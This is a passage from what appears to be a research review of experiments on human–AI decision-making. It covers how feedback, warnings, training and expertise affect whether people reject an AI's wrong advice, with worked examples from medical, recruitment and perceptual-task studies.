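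In studies that gave explanations without feedback, synergy was clearly negative, meaning that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In studies that gave both, the estimate is positive, but its range includes zero, so the combination may have done no better. The probability that synergy was higher with feedback than without it is 97% among studies with explanations and 84% among all studies. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is. That would fit the experiments in which explanations led people to accept advice whether or not it was right.

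None of the 74 studies randomly assigned some people to get feedback and others to get none. The comparison is therefore between experiments that also differed in their tasks, AIs and participants. If researchers who gave feedback also tended to choose tasks where people were better than the AI, synergy would have been higher even if nobody learned anything. Berger and colleagues checked a dozen such differences by adding them to the model one at a time, and feedback was still associated with higher synergy. But this can't rule out several differences acting together, or ones that nobody recorded. Ten feedback studies are also few for this kind of analysis, and only four of them included explanations.

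### Why synergy is a poor guide to rejecting wrong advice

A person and an AI can achieve more synergy even as the person rejects wrong advice less often. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes/no cases and a person alone would be right in 70. She learns from feedback that the AI is better than she had thought.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions | Compared with the AI alone |
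|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 70 | 8 | 78 | −2 |
| After feedback | 78 | 5 | 83 | +3 |

Her synergy went from negative to positive because she now rejects very little right advice. She also got better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ rises from about 0.9 to 1.3). But her threshold moved so far towards acceptance that she misses three more of the AI's errors than before. If those errors are undetected cancers, her employer might consider the extra misses worse than the right advice she used to reject.

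Something similar may have happened in three studies for which Berger and colleagues could follow people from case to case. Over time, people's answers moved closer to those of a better-performing AI only when people had useful information to go on. This learning probably made their decisions more accurate, but it could also have led them to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

If the AI is much better than the person, she can also learn to reject more of its wrong advice and still do worse than the AI alone, because her remaining mistakes lower the score more than the extra rejections raise it. Feedback can also make it harder for the pair to beat the better of the two working alone. When people working alone get feedback too, they learn the task, and where they are better than the AI, the pair has to beat their higher score.

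Bansal and colleagues' experiment, one of the four studies that combined explanations with feedback, used law-test questions and reviews of beer and other products. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the law questions and found that people who received both feedback and explanations were still poor at telling right advice from wrong, at least on average over a session. Expertise doesn't guarantee that people will reject wrong advice either, since physicians in another experiment followed a false classification despite receiving feedback.

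Berger and colleagues think such averages may understate what feedback can do, because they include people's early cases. They call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Those experiments would also have to test whether people still reject wrong advice after the feedback stops, because many people who work with AI advice get no feedback, or get it only months later, and would have to rely on what they had already learned.

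## Experiments on exposure to AI errors and training to catch them

People who get no feedback still encounter the AI's errors, but nobody points them out. They may notice some and become more careful, or they may believe the wrong advice and learn from it.

### Copying an AI's errors

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) used a task that people could do almost perfectly alone. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. A majority of one particular colour meant that the patient was ill. An AI's label, "positive" or "negative", appeared above each picture. The AI labelled most pictures correctly but mislabelled every picture with 40% dark and 60% light cells. These pictures were harder to classify than most, but anyone who looked carefully could see the mistake.

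In one experiment, 199 people each judged 60 pictures. About half of the participants had advice from an AI, which was wrong on ten pictures. They accepted 35% of the wrong labels, while people without the AI misjudged 6% of the same pictures. Everyone then judged 25 more pictures without the AI. People who had worked with it earlier misjudged 18% of the 40/60 pictures, compared with 5% in the other group.

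The AI's error also affected people's answers in new cases. Five of the later pictures had no right answer because they had equal numbers of dark and light cells. On these, people who had worked with the AI gave the answer that matched its bias 58% of the time, compared with 43% for people who had not.

People got worse at rejecting the AI's wrong labels with practice, accepting more of the last five than of the first five. Vicente and Matute attribute this to tiredness, habit or growing trust. People also differed widely. If everyone had been equally likely to accept a wrong label, individual acceptance rates would have had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, but the actual figure was 39. Some people probably accepted nearly all the wrong labels and others hardly any.

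Another experiment found that practising alone first did not protect people from the AI's wrong advice. The 197 participants judged 40 pictures with the AI and 40 without it, some starting with the AI and others without it.

| Order | 40/60 pictures misjudged in the first half | In the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |
| With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |

The people who started alone knew the task, since they got 93% of these pictures right. Yet they accepted wrong labels as often as people who had never practised alone. Noticing that the AI makes mistakes wasn't enough to stop people accepting wrong labels either, because 81% of participants said they had noticed some.

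Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors people still made without the AI. People may have been slow to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI's labels. The results for pictures with equal numbers of cells favour the second explanation, because inattention alone should lead to random guesses rather than a lean towards the AI's answers.

### When the first answer changes too

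People can absorb an AI's bias even if they always answer before seeing its advice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average happier or sadder. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sadder" 53% of the time. An AI trained on these responses answered "sadder" 65% of the time.

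The AI exaggerated the bias because its training answers were noisy. If the faces don't reliably predict people's answers, an AI can predict those answers better by favouring the more common one. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers, 53% of them "sadder", it classified every group of faces as sadder. When they trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "sadder", its bias stayed at 3%.

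Another 50 people then judged 300 groups of faces with the biased AI. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their first answers were "sadder" 51% of the time in the first block and 61% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's didn't drift toward "sadder" in this way. Some of the difference came from the AI's stronger bias and some from its label. People drifted less when the researchers labelled the AI's answers as human, and they did drift when shown human answers labelled as an AI's.

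This completes a loop in which an AI picks up a small bias from people, amplifies it and passes it back to them. But people learn from an accurate AI in the same way. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. After 30 rounds with an AI that overestimated by about 25 points, their own estimates were about 2 points higher than before. After 30 rounds with an accurate AI, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Both effects grew over time in longer follow-up experiments. People said the accurate AI influenced them more, although the two influenced them equally.

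An AI's advice can therefore work like outcome feedback, except that some of it is false. If a trainee adopts the AI's errors, her initial answer will more often be wrong when the AI is wrong. RSR would not capture this damage because it leaves out cases where her initial answer is wrong.

### Warnings

If people copy the AI's errors because they stop looking at the pictures, a warning might prevent this. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments with the tissue task. In the first, which had 175 students, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In the other two, everyone read that AI can help to reduce human error, and some also read a warning that AI systems are not infallible and "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations".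 The AI was again wrong about ten of 60 pictures, and those ten all had the same mix of cells.

The table gives the share of such pictures that people misjudged. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two equally sized subgroups.

| What people read | With the AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
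| Experiment 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy accepted more wrong advice as they went on, while acceptance in the other two groups stayed about the same. Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy, but their evidence is weak because the groups that read "20% wrong" and "80% correct" didn't differ significantly.

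On pictures that the AI got right, all three groups made about equally few mistakes, so the "20% wrong" group was better at telling wrong advice from right, not just rejecting more advice. Telling them apart is easier in this task than in most jobs because anyone who looks at the cells can see the answer. A warning that makes people look therefore also makes them more accurate. A trainee who looks again at a difficult mole may still not know the answer, and a warning might only make her doubt the AI in general.

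Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong was also not enough for people to recognize its individual errors. Students who had read nothing about its accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, but still accepted 29% of its wrong advice.

The general warning nearly halved the acceptance of wrong advice in the second experiment but made little difference in the almost identical third experiment. Across the two experiments, warned people accepted about 24% of the wrong advice and unwarned people about 32%. Both figures are far above the 4% error rate of people who judged the pictures without the AI.

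The third experiment gives some evidence that a warning protects people after they stop using the AI. Once everyone worked alone, unwarned people misjudged significantly more of these pictures than people who had never had the AI, and warned people did not. Vicente and Matute take this to mean that the warning reduced copying. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so the protection may be smaller than it looks. In the first two experiments, warnings made no significant difference to how people judged the new pictures with equal numbers of cells.

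### Does a better AI make people careless?

The AI in the tissue experiments was wrong in a sixth or a quarter of cases. If errors are rarer, checking is worthwhile less often, as models of checking effort predict, and people may miss a larger share of the errors.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were correct. He randomly assigned the recruiters to an AI that was always right, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. Recruiters who had an AI knew how accurate it was.

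The recruiters judged four applications alone and then eight with the AI, and learned after each whether they had been right. The remaining 32, which were the ones that counted, came without feedback. Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application, followed the AI less automatically and judged the candidates more accurately than those with the 85% AI. They also improved over time, and experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

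The gain in accuracy was small. In a critical blog post, *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates from the paper's results that recruiters made 75.4% correct decisions with the worse AI, 74.4% with the better one and 72.3% with none. The worse AI's advantage was significant only on a score that also counted how confident recruiters were, and it was barely significant there.

Recruiters with the 75% AI could tell right recommendations from wrong ones to some extent, though this isn't obvious from their overall accuracy. They were right about as often as the AI was, so their rejections must have corrected about as many errors as they introduced. Since right recommendations outnumbered wrong ones by three to one, the recruiters must have rejected wrong ones at about three times the rate of right ones.

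Recruiters given the 85% accurate AI scored almost 11 percentage points below the AI itself. Even if they rejected none of its wrong recommendations, they must have rejected at least one in eight of the right ones. Had they followed the AI every time, they would have scored 85%. Collins concludes that, if anything, they followed the AI too little, at least for an employer who cares only about the number of correct decisions. Accuracy alone doesn't show how much wrong advice each group rejected.

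It is also unclear whether the difference came from how the AIs were described, from the errors the recruiters saw in practice, or from both. The instructions said that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that this wording mattered more than the percentages. Over the eight practice cases, a recruiter would see an average of two errors with the 75% AI and 1.2 with the 85% AI. The chance of seeing none was about 10% with the worse AI and 27% with the better one.

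### Rare targets and planted errors

Research on visual search gives a separate reason to expect people to miss rare errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it worries people who run airport security and cancer screening, where almost every image shows nothing harmful.

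In a follow-up in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect mainly to a shift in threshold. People who rarely found a target became more willing to answer "nothing there", but their ability to tell pictures with a target from pictures without one hardly changed. Several attempts to correct the threshold failed. The researchers succeeded when they interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. People then kept a better threshold when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

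Airports use a similar remedy called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener soon learns that the picture was a test and whether she caught it. This makes threats seem more common than they are and gives her feedback she would seldom get otherwise.

An employer could do the same with AI advice. Suppose an AI is wrong about 2 invoices in every 100. If the firm adds 10 old invoices with advice known to be wrong, the clerk sees 12 errors in 110 cases, or 11%. She gets regular feedback on errors, and the firm can measure her catch rate without waiting for the AI to fail. The firm would also need to plant cases with correct advice, or it couldn't tell whether she was catching errors or rejecting everything that looked odd.

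The search experiments suggest that, if catching AI errors works like finding tools, planted errors will mostly make the clerk more willing to reject advice, including right advice. She might also get better at telling right advice from wrong if the planted errors share a pattern with the real ones. But a firm can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, and the clerk may learn to spot only those.

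### Training with failures

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on aids such as cockpit automation and alarm systems. It concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, that simple practice doesn't overcome it, and that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. However, these conclusions mostly concern people monitoring machines while doing other tasks, and "training" can mean many things.

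In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid could fail. In the test, those who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, though still not all of it. People who accepted a false diagnosis had generally checked less than others, but the experiment had too few participants to establish that the training made people catch more errors.

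*Experience of automation failures in training* (Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell, 2016) reports a larger experiment on whether such training prepares people for a different kind of failure. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. For one group, the automation always worked. For a second, it sometimes missed faults, and for a third, it found the faults but diagnosed them wrongly. A week later, all three groups faced both kinds of failure.

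People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. They had learned that the system could fail to report a fault, which didn't help them when it reported a fault but named the wrong part. They may also have learned that its alarms were reliable. The groups finished training with different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test. A bad experience in training therefore didn't produce lasting general wariness, and it didn't protect people from a new kind of error.

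Trainers can also explain where an AI fails. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger and colleagues (2025) told some participants about a specific weakness of the AI that was helping them. These participants did better than those who weren't told, mainly when the AI was wrong. After using the system, both groups trusted it about equally, so the improvement seems to come from a better mental model of the AI rather than a loss of trust. This is also the easiest case, because participants only had to recognise an error that someone had already found and described to them.

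### Debugging an AI before using it

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tests the idea that taking an AI's reasoning apart makes people better judges of advice in general. In the experiment, 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI, which highlighted the words that most influenced its advice. After ten reviews, most participants spent eight more "debugging" the AI. They corrected its highlights, said whether its advice was right, and then learned the answers. A control group judged eight reviews in the usual way. Everyone then judged ten more. The AI was right about 80% of the reviews before and after the training, but only half of them during it.

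| People who debugged the AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 64% | 61% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 38% | 30% |
| Correct final decisions | 67% | 63% |

The training did not help people catch more of the AI's errors. They followed less of its correct advice, and their decisions became significantly less accurate. Even before the training, they could hardly tell right advice from wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 64% of the time if that answer was right and 62% if it was wrong. After the training, they kept it 61% of the time if it was right and 70% if it was wrong.

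Several features of the experiment may have contributed to the decline. People practised on an AI that was wrong half the time and then used one that was wrong a fifth of the time, and this kind of mismatch between practice and job makes even good feedback misleading. He and colleagues chose the 50% rate to encourage a critical attitude and to avoid revealing the AI's real accuracy. RAIR fell most, from 43% to 29%, among people who met the AI's worst cases first, though the order of the cases made no significant difference overall. Fatigue may also explain part of the decline, since the session took 51 minutes on average.

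The RSR figures are also rough. The AI was wrong about only two of the ten reviews in each block, so each person contributed at most two cases. Debugging may also have taught the wrong thing. Eight reviews are few for learning a pattern, and learning that the highlights are sometimes unhelpful does little for a person who can't tell a fake review from a real one.

### AI in medical training

*Tool and Tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at West China Hospital that used an AI as a teaching aid rather than having students look for its faults. The 336 second-year medical students attended a one-hour lecture on lung disease and then watched a recorded 25-minute lesson on ten real patients. For half of the students, the lesson included the AI's markings on the scans and its estimates of the chance of cancer, which the lecturer explained. All the students then judged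 whether the growths in 30 other scans were cancerous, half of them with the AI's help. Tissue samples or three years of follow-up had established the right answers.

| AI in the lesson | AI in the test | Correct diagnoses (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 20.3 |
| Yes | No | 21.3 |
| No | Yes | 22.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 24.4 |

The lesson with the AI raised scores on the 30-scan test by about one scan for students tested without the AI and by almost two for those tested with it. The reported rejection rates imply that the AI was correct on about 25 of the 30 scans, so even the best group did no better than the AI alone.

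All of the gain came from accepting right advice.

| Students with the AI in the test | Rejected right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lesson | 22.8% | 66.7% |
| Lesson with the AI | 15.5% | 65.5% |

Students who had trained with the AI were better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ rose from about 1.2 to 1.4), but they caught no more of its errors. Each group made about 420 decisions on wrong advice, so a gain of much more than 5 percentage points is unlikely. But all of those decisions concerned the same five scans, and other errors might have been easier or harder to catch.

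The researchers think the lesson gave students a better mental model of the AI, because familiarity alone should have made them accept more wrong advice too. Another explanation is that two changes cancelled out. The students had learned more about lung scans, which should have helped them reject wrong advice, but they may also have become more willing to accept the AI's advice in general, which would have made them reject less of it. Both changes would make students reject right advice less often, and the rejection rate fell only for right advice.

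Testing the students with an unfamiliar AI that fails on different scans would help to separate these explanations. The experiment didn't record how carefully students checked each scan. The lesson also wasn't designed to teach them to catch mistakes, so a fairer test of whether training can do this would include some of the AI's wrong diagnoses in the lesson and have the lecturer explain how to recognise them.

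## Comparisons of experts and lay workers

The West China students were beginners at reading lung scans, which may be why the lesson with the AI didn't help them catch more of its errors. If inexperience was the reason, doctors with years of experience should reject wrong advice much more reliably. Researchers have compared experts with lay workers or less experienced colleagues in several fields, mostly medicine.

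### Noticing errors without feedback

The expert analogy rests partly on an experiment in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020). In it, 111 people saw 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals, each with a label from a simulated AI and highlights on the parts of the picture that supposedly explained the label. The AI was right about 19 photographs and wrong about 21. About half the participants had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, the study of insects. The rest, mostly computing students, knew little or nothing about it.

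Some people in each group saw all the right labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. All of them had to judge for themselves whether each label was right, and after every five photographs they rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7.

The novices trusted the AI about equally whichever order they saw, and they overestimated its accuracy. The order strongly affected the experts' trust. Those who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared, and 21 of the 28 described this change afterwards. Those who saw the wrong labels first began with low trust and mostly kept it low, although the last 19 labels were all correct. Only 8 of these 27 said their trust had risen, while 11 said they strongly distrusted the AI. One of them noticed that the AI had become much more accurate, but wrote that its early mistakes had been "too scandalous".

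The experts could learn something about the AI without feedback because they could often see when a label was wrong. A lay worker who believes a wrong label learns nothing from the error, no matter how many butterflies she sees. Practice without feedback may therefore teach experts more about an AI than it teaches lay workers.

But the experts learned only how much to trust the AI overall, and two groups who had seen the same 40 labels reached different conclusions. An entomologist who recognises a butterfly can reject a wrong label whether or not she trusts the AI. Her trust matters more for species she doesn't know, where lasting distrust would lead her to reject correct labels too. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen, because Nourani and colleagues measured trust and didn't ask anyone to make a final identification. They also recruited the experts and the computing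 students separately, so the students may have thought better of AI from the start. The findings may not apply to most real systems, because few make all their mistakes in one run.

### Do experts follow AI less?

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of health professionals who used AI advice. Expertise was the factor examined most often, in 34 studies. The table shows how many studies compared experts with non-experts on each outcome.

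| Outcome | Lower for experts | No clear difference | Higher for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, or how helpful it seemed | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Agreement with the AI's advice | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Improvement in performance with the AI | 6 | 9 | 2 |

Experts seem to trust AI less, but only five of the ten studies that looked at their decisions found that they also followed its advice less. The other five may have had too few participants to detect a difference, but we can't tell that from a count of studies. Who counted as an expert also varied. Some studies compared specialists with other qualified doctors, while others compared doctors with students.

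Agreement is a poor measure of how much experts rely on AI advice. An expert who is usually right will agree with a good AI most of the time without being influenced by it. A beginner would have to give up many of her own answers to agree with it that often.

Only 13 of the 45 studies analysed right and wrong advice separately. Jackson and colleagues found two studies that reported experts following wrong advice less often than non-experts. The experts in those two studies could have been more reluctant to follow any advice, unless they followed right advice as often as non-experts did.

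### Rejecting more and rejecting better

The review left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, because a handful of doctors is too few to show how doctors in general differ from lay workers. Some of these smaller studies report results separately for right and wrong advice, which makes it possible to distinguish a general reluctance to follow advice from skill at telling right advice from wrong.

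In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked three professors and five senior and five junior residents (doctors in specialist training) to diagnose 100 photographs of eardrums. Their main task was to decide whether each ear had one of two common diseases or neither. They judged the photographs first without AI and then, three months later, with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. The AI was right about 95 of the 100.

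| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Right with the AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| First diagnosis differed from the AI's | 76 of 300 | 187 of 500 | 236 of 500 |
| Then accepted the AI's diagnosis | 50 (65.8%) | 157 (84.0%) | 188 (79.7%) |
| Accepted diagnoses that were wrong | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Rejections that ended in a right diagnosis | 11 of 26 | 14 of 30 | 8 of 48 |

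When professors disagreed with the AI, they rejected its diagnosis about twice as often as senior residents did. But 42% of the professors' rejections led to a correct diagnosis, compared with 47% of the senior residents'. The counts are so small that one more successful rejection would have raised the professors' figure to 46%.

The share of rejections that succeed is also an incomplete measure, because it leaves out the wrong advice people accepted. The three professors each saw five wrong diagnoses, 15 in total. They accepted two of these and rejected 11 in favour of the right answer, so at most two of their 15 other rejections were of wrong advice and at least 13 were of right advice. The same reasoning gives ranges for all three groups.

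| When the first diagnosis differed from the AI's | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 85–87% | 74–80% | 47–64% |
| Right advice rejected | 21–24% | 6–10% | 15–18% |
| d′ | 1.7–1.9 | 1.9–2.4 | 0.8–1.4 |

Professors caught slightly more of the AI's errors than senior residents but rejected at least twice as large a share of its right advice. On these figures, the two groups were about equally good at telling right advice from wrong, but the professors were less willing to accept any of it. Their reluctance lowered their accuracy because the AI was nearly always right. With the AI, they were less accurate than the senior residents, though they had been almost 14 points ahead without it. If the AI had been wrong in most of the disagreements, the professors' reluctance would have helped them.

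Junior residents seem to have been worse than senior residents at telling right advice from wrong. They rejected more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, which a difference in how readily they rejected advice overall can't explain. Knowledge may therefore help most in the early years of training. But all the wrong advice concerned the same five photographs, and three professors are too few to represent their profession.

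The three-month gap between readings adds to the doubt. In 33 cases, a doctor who had first made the same correct diagnosis as the AI later gave a wrong one, even though the AI's correct answer was on the screen. Yi and colleagues attribute this to doctors' inconsistency from one reading to the next. Some of the apparent acceptances of AI advice must also be changes that doctors would have made without it, and the doctors may have learned something between readings.

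A study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, reports even less favourable results for experts. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed the decisions of 22 doctors who looked for cancer or its early signs in videos of the gullet. Four counted as experts because they had years of experience assessing the condition and expertise in treating its early cancers. The percentages below are calculated from the numbers of decisions that the researchers report.

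| | Experts (4) | Non-experts (18) |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the AI | 71% | 68% |
| Right with the AI | 74% | 75% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 13 of 18 (72%) | 37 of 52 (71%) |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |

The experts kept their own answer 72% of the time both when only they were right and when only the AI was right. They showed no sign of knowing when to keep their answer and when to accept the AI's. The non-experts did slightly better, but there were so few cases that the difference could easily be due to chance.

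These experts were hardly more accurate than the others to begin with, so the label "expert" may reflect their careers more than their skill at this task. But they were more confident, whether or not they were right. Roser and colleagues suggest that this confidence made them rely on their own judgement even when the AI was right. In interviews, doctors often couldn't say why they had ignored the AI, except that its advice "did not feel right". If experience raises confidence faster than accuracy, it could make people worse at knowing their own limits.

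The best evidence that experts are better at rejecting wrong advice comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, regards a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, as the clearest measurement of automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each one, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all right, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

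| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists found the correct category more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. If they had only been warier of the AI, they would have done worse when it was correct, so they must have been better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. They still misclassified more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, compared with fewer than one in five of those with correct suggestions.

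A smaller study of brain scans had similar results. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine doctors rated scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced doctors gave the lowest possible rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The figure for moderately experienced doctors fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced doctors it stayed at 19. But a doctor who ignored the AI would also give the same ratings with and without it, so false alarms alone can't show whether the very experienced doctors were selective about which advice they followed.

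More experienced radiologists were therefore better at telling correct AI advice from wrong advice when reading mammograms, but the professors and the Barrett's experts were not clearly better. Experts can lose their advantage when the AI gives a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, as the bird experts did when the photographs matched the wrong species.

### Two groups of patients with the same disease

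In all of these studies, experts could use what they already knew about the task. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* removes that knowledge to test whether doctors can learn from the results of their own decisions that an AI is wrong. In the first of its two experiments, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) analysed the decisions of 105 people who said they were doctors, with an average of 13 years of professional experience. The participants imagined treating an invented disease with a new drug of unknown effectiveness. An AI had labelled 30 of their 60 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participants decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient had recovered.

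The labels were unrelated to recovery, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After the last patient, the doctors rated how effective the drug was for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

The doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second.

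| AI's label | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 27 | 19 | 3 | 1 | 69.5 |
| Low sensitivity | 17 | 12 | 13 | 3 | 51 |

A doctor who compared recovery rates would have seen that about 70% of treated patients recovered in both groups, so the labels made no difference. But a doctor who went by the number of successes would remember 19 treated patients who recovered in one group and only 12 in the other. The drug would seem to work better for the first group, which would appear to confirm the AI's label, but only because she had followed the label and given the drug to more of that group.

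A doctor who treats nearly everyone in a group, leaving only three patients untreated, can also hardly tell how many would have recovered without the drug. That may be why the doctors misjudged the drug for the group they treated most but were nearly right, on average, about the group they treated less. Their rating of 69.5 is very close to the recovery rate among treated patients, so they may not have subtracted the recoveries that would have happened without the drug.

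An earlier pair of experiments with lay people gives better evidence that the number of patients treated affects what people conclude. In the first, from *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025), 99 internet users did the same task with the same recovery rates. They were randomly assigned a tight or an ample budget for the drug, though both budgets would have paid for all 60 patients. Those with a tight budget gave the drug to fewer of the patients labelled less sensitive and rated it less effective for those patients. The difference in how many patients the two groups treated statistically accounted for the difference in their ratings.

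The labels also influenced people directly. Lay people with an ample budget treated the two groups about equally, so they saw balanced evidence that the drug worked equally well in both. They still rated the drug as more effective for the patients labelled highly sensitive.

Doctors and lay people made the same kind of mistake, but the experiments can't show which group made it more, because they gave the two groups different information. The lay people with an ample budget had read that there was usually money to spare, which may have encouraged them to treat everyone, while nobody told the doctors about a budget. The doctors also knew that the labels came from an AI, whereas the lay people heard only that someone had classified the patients.

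In their second experiment with doctors, Vinas and colleagues used a drug that had no effect. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was zero. The 118 doctors treated 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and rated the drug at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. On average, they left about 19 patients in the low-sensitivity group untreated and saw about 13 of them recover. They had enough information to see that the drug was useless, but most still believed it worked. In this case, following the label improved their judgement a little, because they treated fewer patients in the low-sensitivity group and so could see more recoveries without the drug.

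Vinas and colleagues had already found that 170 psychology students also rated a useless drug as effective, especially for patients labelled sensitive. This difference between patients was larger among students with a tight budget.

The doctors' trust in the labels was somewhat reasonable. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, an individual doctor couldn't rule out a real difference in recovery rates of 25 percentage points. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a good reason not to, and nobody had told them whether this one had been tested. In the first experiment, they rated the classification's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 after seeing all 60 patients. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI was clearly related to how much the labels guided their treatment. Their ratings of the useless drug are harder to excuse, because they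 could have compared treated and untreated patients without deciding whether to believe the AI.

Immediate feedback on every case was therefore not enough. The assembly-line workers who learned Marvin's errors also got immediate feedback, but theirs showed whether Marvin had been right. A patient's recovery doesn't show whether the AI's label was right, because a patient with low sensitivity may recover and a highly sensitive one may not. The doctors had to compare many patients to judge the labels, and their medical training doesn't seem to have made that easy.

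The experiments used an invented disease, so they provide limited evidence about doctors at work, who know their patients' histories and something about the drugs they prescribe. They do show that a wrong classification can mislead doctors when their medical knowledge doesn't apply.

### What the gap can show about learning

Where experts reject wrong advice better than beginners do, some or all of the gap may arise because weaker workers are more likely to leave the profession. For example, if half of 100 new radiologists catch 20% of an AI's errors and the other half catch 50%, the average is 35%. If 40 of the weaker half and 10 of the stronger half leave over the next ten years, the remaining 50 catch 44% on average, even though none of them has improved.

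Even if the experts learned their skill, they probably didn't learn it from working with an AI. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were responding to what they thought was a new product. The doctors in the Barrett's study reported little experience with AI-assisted endoscopy, averaging about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. These results help to show how much knowing the task helps when the AI makes a mistake, but they provide very little evidence about how handling thousands of cases with an AI's answer on the screen affects someone.

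How today's experts trained also matters. The ear professors and their junior residents differ in age, position and training as well as knowledge. Yi and colleagues warn that habitually using a diagnostic AI during training could affect how doctors develop their own skills, but their study couldn't test this.

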